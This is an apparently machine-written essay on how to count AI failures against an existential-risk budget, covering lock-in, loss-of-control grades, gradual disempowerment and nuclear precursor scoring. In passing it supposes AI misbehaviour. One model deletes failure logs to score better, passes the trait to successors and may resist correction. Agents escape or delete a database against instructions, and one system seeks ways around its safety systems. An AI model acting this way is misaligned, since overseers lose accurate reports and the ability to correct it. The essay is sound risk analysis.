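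Whether human extinction counts as unrecoverable depends on whose recovery is meant, which most definitions of recovery leave unstated. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill, puts the chance that another species would eventually rebuild civilisation at more than 50% if humans died out but most other mammals survived, though this could take hundreds of millions of years. If it never happened, MacAskill thinks there is about a 50% chance that aliens would eventually settle this part of the universe. If AI systems killed everyone, they would probably go on to build a civilisation of their own. These numbers are guesses, and a budget that specifies the recovery of humanity doesn't need them.

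### Could humanity rebuild after a collapse?

Rodriguez (2020), in *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction*, examined whether the survivors of a collapse would die out fairly directly, and reached a mostly reassuring answer. Wiblin and Harris (2021), in *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all*, discuss Rodriguez's finding that catastrophes often affect the world unevenly and may leave some regions largely unharmed. In Rodriguez's analysis, as few as 300 survivors could restore the human population.

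Growing from 300 people to 8 billion takes about 25 doublings, or around 1,700 years at 1% growth a year. A budget with a deadline of a few centuries would therefore count the collapse as unrecovered even if everything went well.

Humanity is much more likely to survive a collapse if the survivors live in many separate groups. Suppose there are 80 groups, each with a 90% chance of dying out. If their fates are independent, the chance that they all die out is 0.9⁸⁰, or about 1 in 4,600. But if the same thing threatens every group, that chance could be close to 90%. A long winter would threaten many groups together, and an AI system that was looking for survivors might threaten them all. Such shared threats are the main reason to be careful about applying Rodriguez's conclusion to AI.

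Rodriguez also addressed a narrower question than a failure budget must cover. She did not estimate how likely the catastrophes were, or whether a collapse would lead to permanent technological stagnation or an inescapable dystopia. She also set aside the possibility of a second catastrophe. A small chance of direct extinction therefore doesn't imply a high chance of full recovery. Survivors could repopulate the world but never regain modern medicine, or regain it under a regime much worse than today's governments.

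Little research exists on this question. 80,000 Hours, the careers organisation that published the interview, says Rodriguez may have spent more time on it than anyone else. It also says the answer matters so much to some people because of an argument by the philosopher Derek Parfit. He argued that extinction would be a far greater tragedy than the death of even 99% of people, because it would also prevent all future generations from existing. If he was right, the probability that the survivors recover could matter more than how many people die at the start.

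### How AI could make a regime last

Past dictatorships have ended because leaders died, successors wanted different things, people rebelled, or other countries defeated them. Advanced AI might remove all of these causes. The best-known argument is in *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that could do nearly any intellectual work a person can. MacAskill summarises how a government without rivals could use it to preserve a constitution:

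1. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as its goal.
2. It gives the AGI enough power to do so, for example by making every military and police robot obey the constitution.
3. It stores copies of the AGI in many places, so that no single accident can destroy it.
4. It regularly reloads the original version to check that the working copies still have the same goals.

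The last step is the most important because it addresses gradual change. A court today has to interpret what the writers of an old constitution wanted, whereas the regime could ask a perfect copy of the original enforcer.

MacAskill adds other ways values could persist. Rulers might live indefinitely, or copy their minds into computers. A regime could also design new AI citizens to approve of it, and it wouldn't need to watch anyone who was certain never to rebel. Values could also persist without a single world government. Two countries could have AGIs enforce a treaty between them, or each could keep its territory indefinitely if defending it became much easier than attacking it.

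The economist Robin Hanson was unconvinced by an earlier version of this argument in MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), Hanson argues that immortality doesn't keep values stable. Firms, cities and nations can outlive any person, yet their values often change a great deal. Software can last forever, but in practice it changes and degrades. Immortality doesn't bring power either, since many immortals could compete with one another. Hanson thinks permanent rule could arise only if one AI rapidly outgrew all its rivals, and he doubts that this will happen. He adds that any ruler of Earth would probably face alien competitors in about a billion years.

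The point about aliens matters little for a budget, because a dictatorship that lasts a million years is unrecoverable by any standard a company or government would use. The point about software is better. Checking against a stored original should catch many changes, but the constitution still has to cover situations its writers never imagined, and a faithful copy could give a bad answer to a new question. The regime also has to give an AGI exactly the goals it wants. Nobody knows how to do that reliably, which is why many people worry about AI.

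Permanence also doesn't require perfect control from the start. MacAskill calls his reason "lock-in escape velocity". A government that can keep power for 10 years might use them to secure the next 20, then use those to secure another 40. Whether this leads to permanent rule depends on how quickly the risk of losing power falls:

| Chance that the regime falls | Chance that it lasts about 10,000 years | Chance that it never falls |
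|---|---|---|
| 10% in every ten years | Practically zero | Zero |
| 10% in each period, with each period twice as long as the last | 35% | Zero |
| 10% in the first period, then half as much in each longer period | 81% | 81% |

All three regimes look the same for the first ten years. Much of the disagreement between Hanson and MacAskill is about which row AI would put a regime in, and historical evidence can't resolve this because no past ruler had AI. MacAskill isn't confident that permanent lock-in will happen, and accepts that a dictator might later choose to give up power.

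He also sees no clear boundary between lock-in and weaker kinds of lasting influence. Finnveden and colleagues call a feature of the world locked in when its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before some moment and is much less uncertain afterwards. "Notably" and "much less" are matters of degree, which makes it hard to sort catastrophes into recoverable and unrecoverable ones.

### Grading loss of control

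Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) wrote a "Loss of Control Playbook" for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research to give policymakers clearer categories. They found that even the two most widely agreed definitions of loss of control conflict. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI defines it as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, which need not be permanent. The International AI Safety Report defines it as AI systems operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". An agent that deletes a database against instructions might count as a loss of control under the code, but not under the report, because its owners can still switch it off.

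Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios involving loss of control. Only 12 were concrete enough for an estimate of the economic damage. They then proposed three grades:

| Grade | How hard it is to contain | Economic damage | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Fairly easy | Below about $1.4 billion | An agent deletes a company's database |
| Bounded loss of control | Difficult and perhaps very costly, but possible | Between the two limits | AI locks administrators out of critical systems, and hospitals and ports slow to a crawl |
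| Strict loss of control | Impossible | About $550 trillion, as an illustration | Human extinction |

The lower limit is an inflation-adjusted figure from a US government assessment of national threats. The upper limit marks an existential catastrophe. Eight of the 12 scenarios fall in the middle grade, and the other four all involve human extinction.

The grades are meant to reflect both severity and persistence. Persistence is how difficult the harm is to interrupt, so it covers containment but not repair. Stix and colleagues compare interrupting the harm to stopping a row of dominoes from falling, without standing the fallen ones back up. A pandemic that killed half of humanity and then died out would need no further containment, but its effects would last for generations.

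The grades don't measure even persistence separately. Stix and colleagues used the same dollar figure for both axes because the scenarios rarely gave enough detail to estimate persistence. They argue that the two axes are roughly equivalent for the scenarios they plotted, which is plausible for disasters that grow until someone stops them. But the dollar figure is a poor measure of persistence for some harms. A leak of private data that costs $1 million counts as a deviation even though nobody can undo it, and a $2 billion power cut counts as bounded loss of control even if engineers restore the power the same day.

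The scale also gives similar scores to very different outcomes near the top. It runs from 0 to 100, and each tenfold increase in damage adds about 7 points. If the death of half of humanity did half as much economic damage as extinction, it would score 98 for persistence and extinction would score 100. Only two points would then separate an unrecoverable catastrophe from one that humanity would probably recover from, a distinction that matters for an existential risk budget.

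Stix and colleagues leave human disempowerment out of scope because it is too uncertain. This excludes the cases where the line between recoverable and unrecoverable is hardest to draw. A lasting dictatorship might do little economic damage, and benevolent AI rule might make everyone richer, so dollar losses would be a poor measure of either. They base their upper limit on Ord's idea of existential catastrophe, but none of their scenarios above that limit is a dystopia.

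The taxonomy still separates today's misbehaving agents from national and global disasters, as intended, though Stix and colleagues say its boundaries aren't exact and warn that people may find it hard to tell when control was lost. Chin and colleagues criticize the playbook for grading the loss of control without defining control itself. Their own definition would be more useful for a budget because the people setting the budget would have to specify whose control they mean, but it doesn't tell them how likely anyone is to get control back.

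### Yes or no, or a probability?

A budget could label each kind of catastrophe recoverable or unrecoverable and count only the unrecoverable ones. Or it could multiply the chance of each catastrophe by the chance that humanity never recovers. Suppose a regulator caps the yearly chance of existential catastrophe from AI at 10 in 100,000, and its experts give these (invented) estimates:

| Catastrophe | Chance per year | Chance humanity never recovers | Charge to the budget |
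|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic that kills half of humanity | 100 in 100,000 | 1% | 1 in 100,000 |
| Global AI-enforced dictatorship | 20 in 100,000 | 40% | 8 in 100,000 |
| Extinction | 2 in 100,000 | 100% | 2 in 100,000 |

The total is 11 in 100,000, slightly over the cap. If the regulator instead counts only catastrophes from which recovery is unlikely, extinction is the only one that qualifies. The total falls to 2 in 100,000, and the AI companies appear to have most of their budget left.

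If the experts raised their estimate of the chance of never escaping the dictatorship from 40% to 60%, the total calculated with probabilities would rise from 11 to 15 in 100,000. The total calculated with labels would jump from 2 to 22, because the dictatorship would now count as "unrecoverable". A modest change of opinion about something nobody can measure would then move the industry from a fifth of its cap to more than twice the cap, so everyone with an interest in the result would argue about that one label.

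Labels also hide some increases in risk. If the pandemic became ten times as likely, the labelled total would stay the same, because the pandemic is labelled "recoverable". The total based on probabilities would rise by 9 in 100,000, nearly the whole cap, because there is a 1% chance of never recovering from the pandemic.

Yes-or-no labels are easier to enforce than probabilities. Waghmare and Sufi's rule that agents never take an irreversible action alone is easier to apply than one that depends on the difference between 97% and 98%, a difference companies could haggle over. But companies could also haggle over whether to label a world dictatorship permanent, and the label would hide how uncertain the answer is. A regulator can use yes-or-no rules for individual actions, because someone can check whether a backup exists, and use probabilities for catastrophes, where no such check is possible.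 Since the probability estimates are so poor, the regulator should also ask for a range and count the pessimistic end against the budget.

Probabilities can't determine what counts as recovery. Suppose half of a regulator's experts think permanent rule by benevolent AI would be a catastrophe and half think it would be fine. Recording this split as a 50% probability of catastrophe would be a mistake, because the experts may agree completely about what would happen and disagree only about whether it would be bad. Someone with the authority to decide that question has to do so before the regulator can set the failure budget.

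## Irreversible failures that look minor when they happen

An error log records how much harm a failure does at the time, so it can miss failures that are harmful mostly because of what they stop people from doing later.

A misfiled invoice costs the fleet's company only $10 because a clerk moves it to the right folder. Suppose the company decides that its agents can manage without the clerks, and lets the clerks go to save $5 million a year. Nothing fails that day, so the company charges nothing to its failure budget. But a misfiled invoice might now cost $100, because nobody finds it until a supplier complains. With a million misfiled invoices a year, the yearly cost would rise from $10 million to $100 million, although the agents are as reliable as before. The company can at least hire new clerks, but leaving a step out of the failure budget matters much more when nobody can reverse it.

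### Stolen or published model weights

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how the model behaves. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model, or retrain it to remove its safeguards. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can fix a flaw for every user at once or switch the model off, but it can do neither to a copy on somebody else's computer.

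If thieves copied the weights of the fleet's model, the company might spend $50,000 on an investigation and log the theft as a modest failure. A year later, researchers might discover that a little extra training makes the model very good at breaking into hospital networks. The company could quickly fix its own copy, but not the stolen ones. The log would still show a $50,000 loss unless someone revised the entry.

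Deliberately publishing a model's weights is just as permanent. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, a critique of theories that AI will undermine society gradually, Jedlička (2026) counts the choice between publishing a model's weights and selling access to the model among the early decisions that shape how AI develops. A company that withholds its weights can still publish them later, but it can't withdraw them once they are published.

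Even so, not every release is a disaster. Publishing a model lets outside researchers study it and lets customers keep using it if its maker goes out of business. An old model may also become less dangerous as defences improve. Giving every release the maximum weight in a budget would be a mistake, just as it would be for every email.

### Flaws that pass to later models

Companies can use existing models to write training material for new models and to grade the new models' answers, which can pass on flaws. Jedlička uses the term "foundational imprints" for early technical and policy choices that leave lasting traces in later models.

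For example, the fleet's model might sometimes delete its log after a failed task, because in training it got better scores when the log contained fewer errors. An auditor who found one deleted log might record it as a $10 failure. But the company also uses the model to grade its successor, and the model doesn't penalize deleted logs. Three generations later, every model the company runs sometimes deletes its log after a failed task, and none can be relied on to penalize this in other models.

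The company can reverse this if it still has a model and training data from before the flaw appeared. If it has deleted them, it may have to start again, and even that may be impossible if the flaw leads the models to resist correction. Jedlička says such traits may pass to successors, which makes this mechanism plausible, but he does not estimate how common it is.

### Dependence that makes withdrawal too costly

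While a system is working well, people can also lose the ability to stop using it. Jedlička points out that coordination, past spending and routine often make a technology hard to replace, even if it isn't the best one available. His example is railway track width. Britain settled its "gauge war" by law in 1846, and the Union's victory in the American Civil War helped one width replace more than twenty incompatible ones. Once tracks and trains all fit one width, changing it means replacing almost everything.

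A tax office that hands its work to AI agents could gradually lose the ability to take it back. In the first year, its staff could resume the work within a week. After ten years, the experienced staff have retired, and switching off the agents would stop tax collection for months. If the office then finds that the agents favour certain taxpayers, it may keep using the agents because switching them off would do more harm than the unfairness. Withdrawal could also be politically difficult. Jedlička imagines workers, suppliers and investors whose livelihoods depend on AI forming a powerful bloc to defend it.

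### How small harms could accumulate

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh thinks that many limited harms could together cause an existential catastrophe. As Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, points out, most writing on the subject imagines a sudden event, such as a superintelligent AI seizing control. Ord even builds this into his idea of existential catastrophe, which he treats as a single decisive event. Kasirzadeh's "accumulative hypothesis" has five steps:

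1. Many different AI systems each cause limited harm in their own area.
2. The harm spreads through particular connections, for example from financial markets to governments.
3. Harms from different sources make each other worse.
4. As they build up, society becomes less able to correct itself.
5. A shock that a healthier society would have survived then causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

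She illustrates this with a story set in 2035. Deepfakes and mass surveillance have destroyed trust in the media and governments, and automated trading has made markets unstable. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off power across three continents. Markets crash, people riot, governments are too busy with problems at home to work together, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

An incident log would show each deepfake and market fall as a small, closed case, and the blackout as the catastrophe. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of an attack large enough to cause such a blackout, and a healthy society would fail to recover from one in 10,000 of these attacks. If years of smaller harms raised that failure rate to one in 100, the yearly chance of an unrecoverable collapse would rise from 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000, without any increase in attacks.

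The fifth step is the weakest. To the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects, Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is much more closely connected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows that a local problem can quickly become a global one, but the world recovered, partly because the same connections helped distribute vaccines. Even in her story, irreversible collapse is a serious possibility rather than a certainty.

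She also answers the objection that nobody could keep track of so many interacting harms. She thinks the complexity is realistic and proposes a network of regulators that each watch one sector and share what they find, much as financial regulators watch for threats to the whole banking system. However, she leaves the choice of danger thresholds to other work and lists early warning signs as an open problem. A failure budget can't use the hypothesis without them, because it needs a number to compare with its limit.

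### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how a catastrophe could happen without a final shock. Their premise is that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. Employers need workers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and a culture that left its members unable to work or raise children would die out.

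They next assume that AI will do more and more of this work better or more cheaply than people can. Institutions then have less reason to look after people, and people have less power to make them do so. Losses in one area also cause losses in others, since those who control the economy can influence politics and culture. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that humanity could permanently lose its influence over its own future, even if AI never improves suddenly and no AI system tries to seize power.

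*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, a 2025 catalogue of AI risks, describes gradual loss of control as having no single cause or defining event. A budget that counts failures would therefore miss it, because a company that replaced a worker with AI or a ministry that automated a decision could accurately record each step as a success.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes, disputes the conclusion that everyone would lose power. Even if nobody earned wages, some people would still own the AI companies and other capital, and governments could tax the income. The people in charge could also ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose control, and they would be few enough to agree on a response. The notes estimate that the disempowerment of all humans by AI systems that do what their developers intend is about a tenth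 as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

This is a good objection to total disempowerment, but it is less reassuring for a failure budget, because most people would lose their influence either way and permanent rule by a few hundred owners could also be an existential catastrophe. The notes also describe a version of the argument that their author found more convincing than expected. In it, about 20 leading AI companies compete for customers who prefer AI systems that flatter them and play down distant dangers. Truthful advice is available, but only a shrinking minority wants it.

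The notes also argue that people can deal with gradual problems as they appear, when they will understand the problems better and have more capable AI to help. This assumes that people can tell which changes are harmful while they still have the power to act. Christiano imagined a world with so many safeguards that any big change had to happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days. He thought AI could cause enormous trouble even then if people couldn't understand what it was doing, because the situation could deteriorate in a thousand small steps that made no sense to them.

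Jedlička objects that Kasirzadeh, like Kulveit and colleagues, includes only the feedback that makes things worse. People also resist. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and film and television writers went on strike in 2023 partly to demand rules on AI. Many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise. Jedlička also expects AI to spread differently in Europe, China and the United States, which makes disempowerment less likely to be global.

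These are reasons to lower the probability. But Jedlička accepts that the direct effects of the machine-breaking were often short-lived, and a strike works only if the employer needs the strikers. If Kulveit and colleagues are right about AI replacing human labour, strikes, one of the main ways of resisting, would become less effective as people had more reason to resist.

### The value of keeping a choice open

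Economists have a way to value a choice that someone gives up. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and Henry's *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets* (1974) developed it for cases like building on wild land, which nobody can restore if it later proves to have been worth more untouched. OECD guidance on cost-benefit analysis defines "quasi-option value" as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision.

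Suppose an AI company is deciding whether to publish a model's weights, and publication would benefit the public by $20 million this year. Next year it would bring another $50 million in benefits if the model is safe, but cause $150 million in harm if criminals can adapt it. The model has an 80% chance of being safe, and tests will show whether it is by the end of this year.

| Choice | This year | Next year, on average | Total |
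|---|---|---|---|
| Publish now | $20 million | $10 million (0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 150) | $30 million |
| Never publish | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Wait, then publish only if safe | $0 | $40 million (0.8 × 50) | $40 million |

Waiting is the best option, although publishing now does the most good this year and is much better than never publishing. By waiting, the company gives up $20 million this year but avoids a 20% chance of $150 million in harm, which is worth $30 million on average. The company doesn't have to be especially cautious to reach this conclusion, because the table uses ordinary averages.

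If the company could recall the weights, it would publish now and withdraw them after bad test results. That would be worth $60 million on average, compared with $30 million for publishing without a recall. On the day of the release, the company therefore gives up the ability to recall the weights, which is worth $30 million, but an error log would show no loss because the model hasn't harmed anyone.

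Waiting isn't always better. If the chance of danger were 10%, waiting would avoid only $15 million of expected harm and still cost $20 million. The benefit also depends on learning something while waiting. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) note in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive over time whether or not anyone built on the land. But people learn a lot about an AI model by using it. If only publication could reveal the danger, the company would learn nothing by waiting and would lose the $20 million.

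The company may be able to avoid the dilemma by offering the model through its own servers, so that it can learn from use and still withdraw the model. Partial steps like this complicate the theory. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that some of his conclusions needed changing when people could choose how much to develop. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* found that the case for holding back from irreversible steps applies more widely than economists had recognised, but that it fails if people are very reluctant to shift consumption from one period to another.

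Delay can also close options. A company that holds back a useful medical model can't help the patients who die in the meantime. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) similarly argues that governments must pass a tax on tokens, the units of text that AI models process, before they come to depend on AI for revenue, because that dependence would give them less reason to care about citizens' needs. The paper compares them with governments that depend on oil revenue. Norway grew rich on oil and remained a democracy, but it was already a democracy when it found the oil, which fits the advice to set the rules early.

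### What a budget could record

Besides immediate harm, a failure budget could record three things about each important step:

| Record | Question to answer | What people have measured |
|---|---|---|
| Options closed | Which later choices are gone, and who could restore them? | Reversibility of single actions, as in Waghmare and Sufi's ratings |
| Cost of reversal | How much time and money would it take to go back? | Time to restore data, and agents' success at repairing errors in simulations |
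| Dependence | How much of the work could people do without the AI? | Very little, though a company could test it |

The existing measurements cover individual actions and computer systems, not whole societies. Kulveit and colleagues call for research to estimate how disempowered people are. A budget can't include disempowerment as a number until someone produces a usable estimate.

Dependence within a company is much easier to measure. The fleet's managers could switch off the agents for a day each year, much as Google rehearses restoring its backups, and measure what share of the urgent work the staff can finish. If that share fell from 60% one year to 20% the next, they would know that they were losing the ability to withdraw the agents, even if the agents hadn't made any serious mistakes. The exercise would also keep the staff in practice.

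One objection is that almost every action closes some option, and so does doing nothing. For example, a company that hires one applicant may lose the others for good.

A budget can deal with most of this by charging for the value of the lost choice:

charge = chance that people will want to reverse the step × loss if they can't

If one irreversible email in 1,000 is a mistake that costs $10, the charge is one cent per email. If all of the fleet's 80 million irreversible actions a year were like emails, the charge would total $800,000 a year. Publishing the weights in the example would cost 20% × $150 million, or $30 million, nearly 40 times that yearly total.

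However, the company would have to estimate both numbers, and it may want to publish the weights. For the gradual loss of human influence, nobody has a sound basis for either number, so a short list of steps that need advance approval would be more reliable than a charge. The list could include publishing the weights, deleting the last clean copy of the training data and dismissing the last people who can do the work by hand.

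## Which failures count against an existential risk budget

An existential risk budget caps the total probability of existential catastrophe that people will accept over a stated period. People have to track use of the budget by counting something other than existential catastrophes, because the count would end with the first one. They disagree about whether to include failures from which humanity recovers.

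### A budget that never refills

If pₜ is the chance of existential catastrophe in period t, given that humanity has survived until then, the chance of surviving every period is the product of the chances of surviving each one. The total risk is therefore:

total risk = 1 − ∏(1 − pₜ)

In 2020 Ord estimated the existential risk from all causes at about 1 in 6 over the following century. He didn't expect humanity to survive many centuries at that level. Over ten centuries, the chance of survival would be (5/6)¹⁰, or about 16%. The table compares this with three lower levels of risk:

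| Risk | Chance of surviving 1,000 years | Chance of surviving indefinitely |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 6 every century | 16% | Zero |
| 1% every century | 90% | Zero |
| 1% in the first century, then a tenth lower each century | 94% | 90% |
| 1% in the first decade, then half as much each decade | 98% | 98% |

The last path has about twice as much risk as the second in the first century, but its total risk never reaches 2%. At a constant 1% per century, humanity would last only about 100 more centuries on average, so a lasting budget requires risk to keep falling.

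The third path is Ord's own example, quoted at length in *What is existential security*, a forum post about his book. Ord wants humanity to set a "strict risk budget" for its entire future and calls it a "non-renewable resource". He thinks risk could keep falling without a constant increase in effort, because some measures, such as better institutions, reduce it for many centuries at once. Humanity may also run out of dangerous new technologies to invent. The post adds that a constant risk would be acceptable if it were low enough. At 1 in 100 trillion a year, the total over a trillion years would be about 1%.

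A government could easily refill such a budget by accident. Suppose it accepts a total risk of 2% for all time and uses half of that in the first decade without a catastrophe. Officials could then argue that the danger from that decade has passed, so they have the full 2% again. If they did this every decade and used the full 2% each time, the total risk would reach 18% within a century. The budget therefore has to count every risk taken, including those that didn't lead to a catastrophe.

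### The case for counting only existential failures

Under Bostrom's "maxipok" rule of thumb, people who want to do the most good impartially should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Beyond Existential Risk*, trace the rule to Bostrom's earlier argument that, for one kind of utilitarian, minimising existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four".

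The main reason is the size of the loss. Suppose humanity would otherwise flourish for another million years. A disaster that set civilisation back 500 years would take away one part in 2,000 of that future, and extinction would take away all of it. By this measure, a 1 in 2,000 chance of extinction is as bad as a guaranteed setback of 500 years.

Whether a failure can be repaired also matters. A charge against a budget that never refills is permanent, which makes more sense for a permanent loss than for a repairable one. If an AI error blacked out a country in 2030 and engineers restored the power within a week, it would be odd for the blackout still to reduce the risk people could take in 2230.

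The fleet example gave a third reason: in a mixed account, savings on minor slips can hide a growing chance of ruin.

These are good arguments for measuring the budget in a single unit, the probability of existential catastrophe, but they don't settle which events should change that probability. Someone who fully accepted maxipok but thought a certain war would double the chance of extinction would want the budget to include that war.

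### Disasters that make later catastrophe more likely

Ord calls something an "existential risk factor" if it increases existential risk from other sources. He took the idea from global health, where researchers ask how much illness would disappear if nobody smoked, as well as how much comes from each disease. He has suggested that removing the possibility of great-power war might eliminate as much as a tenth of this century's existential risk. He estimates the total at 1 in 6, so a tenth is about 1.7 percentage points, far more than his estimate of 1 in 10,000 for all natural risks combined. Both numbers are judgements, but great-power war could add much less risk than he thinks and still add more than asteroids and volcanoes.

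An AI failure could add to existential risk in the same way. Suppose an AI-run cyberattack starts a war that kills 10 million people. Humanity recovers, so a budget that counts only existential failures would not include the attack. But the countries at war might also rush out military AI with fewer safety checks. If that raised the chance of existential catastrophe over the next decade from 1% to 1.5%, the attack would have permanently used up half a percentage point of the existential risk budget.

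Smaller harms might together cause an existential catastrophe. Kasirzadeh compares them to greenhouse gas emissions, which each seem minor but together change the climate. The comparison helps explain why someone might count small failures against the budget, but nobody has a unit for lost social resilience comparable to a tonne of carbon dioxide.

The 10 million deaths would matter even if they had no effect on the distant future. This is a strong objection to having only an existential risk budget, since a government with no other budget would not count those deaths. It is a weaker reason to include them in that budget, because the government could set a separate limit on them. A separate limit would also stop anyone from offsetting deaths today against a small reduction in the chance of extinction.

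Counting only existential failures still leaves two practical problems. Experts may not know whether a catastrophe is permanent, even after it happens. Recoverable failures are also the only ones people can observe and survive to learn from, so a budget that ignored them would look the same after a decade with fifty narrow escapes as after a decade with none.

### Permanent losses that are only partial

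MacAskill and Assadi criticise maxipok for a different reason. They agree that reducing existential risk is important, but argue that people can also change the long-term future in less drastic ways. In their main example, terrorists with advanced bioweapons have a 1% chance of causing human extinction this century. A strong world government would eliminate that risk, but it would also make society permanently more authoritarian and less diverse, reducing the value of the future by 5%.

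They divide the effect of any action into two parts:

change in expected value = (P₁ − P₀)K₀ + P₁(K₁ − K₀)

P is the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K is the average value of the future if humanity avoids it. The subscripts 0 and 1 mean without and with the action. If a future without the world government is worth 100, the calculation is:

(1 − 0.99) × 100 + 1 × (95 − 100) = 1 − 5 = −4

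Applying maxipok means counting only the first part, the gain of 1, and so choosing the world government, even though the second part makes it the worse choice.

Bostrom's defence is that the idea of existential risk is most useful if likely futures are either very good or very bad. A 5% loss would then hardly ever arise. MacAskill and Assadi consider three reasons to expect such a divide:

- Any reasonably good civilisation might eventually improve until it was close to the best possible. They reply that a permanent dictator could find out what was morally best and not care.
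- Value might have an upper limit that most good futures nearly reach. They reply that there seems to be no similar limit on how bad things can get, so futures could still vary widely in how bad they were.
- The best uses of resources might be so much better than all others that anything else would be nearly worthless. They are undecided about this, but point out that different groups might each control part of space. If only some of them used their share in the best way, the total could still fall anywhere between the extremes.

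A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a forum post about the essay, replied that most permanent changes of this kind would leave a future less than 10% as good as it could have been, and so would count as existential catastrophes themselves. The commenter accepted some exceptions, such as an even split of the universe between a civilisation that does good things with its half and one that doesn't.

Even if MacAskill and Assadi are right, their argument supports counting permanent losses in proportion to their size, not counting failures from which humanity fully recovers. The world government would then receive a credit of 1 and a charge of 5. But a regulator would have to estimate what share of all future value people lose by living under a more authoritarian government, and countries would probably not agree on the answer. A budget measured in the probability of catastrophe is narrower but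 much easier to use, and a government could decide separately about permanent changes such as a new world constitution.

### How nuclear regulators score near misses

A compromise is to charge each event for how much it raised the probability of existential catastrophe:

charge = P(catastrophe, given the event) − P(catastrophe, without it)

A narrow escape can use up part of an existential risk budget, while a disaster that doesn't affect existential risk uses none. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has similarly scored events at power plants since 1979 by how close they came to core damage, which means serious damage to the reactor's fuel.

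When something disturbs a reactor, such as a loss of outside power, analysts in NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* calculate the chance of core damage given that disturbance and any equipment that failed. If equipment was broken but nothing disturbed the reactor, they calculate how much the fault raised the chance of core damage over the time it lasted. When both happen, they use the higher result.

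An event that scores at least 1 in a million is generally a precursor, although the threshold for disturbances can be higher at some plants. An important precursor scores at least 1 in 10,000, and a significant one at least 1 in 1,000. NRC's *Final ASP Analysis* (2025) gives a score of 3 in a million to a relief valve at the South Texas plant that failed to open from the control room in October 2024. Several faults discovered at the Davis-Besse plant in 2002, including damage to the top of the reactor vessel, scored 6 in 1,000. That is 2,000 times the valve's score, although neither event damaged a core.

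NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) sets out how analysts reach a score:

1. The plant's owner reports the event, and a contractor screens out about 85% of reports.
2. An analyst takes a computer model of that plant and changes it to match what happened.
3. The analyst first calculates the chance of core damage without repairs by the crew, then considers what the crew could have done to recover.
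4. Other staff check the result, and the owner has 30 days to comment on any precursor.

Recoverability is therefore already part of the score, so nobody needs to apply a separate discount for it.

The results also show why a plain count would mislead. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024. Two of them account for about 65% of the total risk, so their average risk was nearly 70 times that of the others.

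Scores for overlapping faults can't simply be added. Suppose an emergency generator fails its monthly test, and engineers find that it hadn't worked since the previous test. If the plant's other generator was out for five days of maintenance that month, the plant had no working emergency generator for those five days. The NRC's analysts look for such overlaps because two faults together can be much more dangerous than each alone. For an AI company, an overlap might be a week when its monitoring had failed and its agents had unrestricted internet access.

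### What AI would need

Sattison (2004), in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, describes the conditions that made this programme possible. US law already required plants to report every safety failure, inspectors worked permanently at each site, and the penalties were so severe that compliance was "virtually absolute". Reporting of AI failures is nowhere near as complete. He also says a precursor programme needs risk models mature enough for people to trust that the models include the possible accident sequences.

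The first nuclear models were fairly crude. They used standard diagrams for two types of reactor and covered only four kinds of initial problem. Analysts still found 169 precursors among about 19,400 reports in the first study, so an AI regulator wouldn't need a perfect model to start.

But even those crude models had advantages that models of AI risk lack. Engineers knew how a reactor could overheat and could estimate from operating records how often backup systems failed. Nobody has similar records for the steps between an escaped AI agent and human extinction. A capable AI system, unlike a reactor, might also look for ways around its safety systems.

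A regulator could also charge for the same risk twice. Suppose experts expect a serious escape by AI agents in one year out of ten. They put the chance of existential catastrophe at 5 in a million in a year without an escape and 55 in a million in a year with one. The average is 10 in a million:

0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 55 = 10

The regulator could charge 10 every year, based on the forecast, or wait until the end of the year and charge 5 or 55, depending on what happened. Both methods charge an average of 10 a year. If it charged 10 in advance and then added 50 whenever agents escaped, the average would be 15, which is 50% more than the experts' estimate.

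It would still have to change its forecast if the escape showed that the experts had been wrong. For example, two escapes in the first two years would be a good reason to doubt that escapes happen only once in ten years.

### One incident under three rules

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents shows how much depends on which failures count. Suppose a regulator had allowed AI companies a combined existential risk of 100 in a million for that year. All the numbers in this example are invented.

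If the regulator counts only existential failures, the attack costs nothing.

If the regulator charges for all harm according to severity, it needs a way to convert damage into existential risk. Suppose the attack cost £20 million, and the regulator values the loss of everyone alive at £13 quadrillion, as British safety figures would imply. The charge is then about 1.5 in a billion, or one part in 65,000 of the year's allowance. It is this small because the method measures only the damage the attack did and ignores the danger it created.

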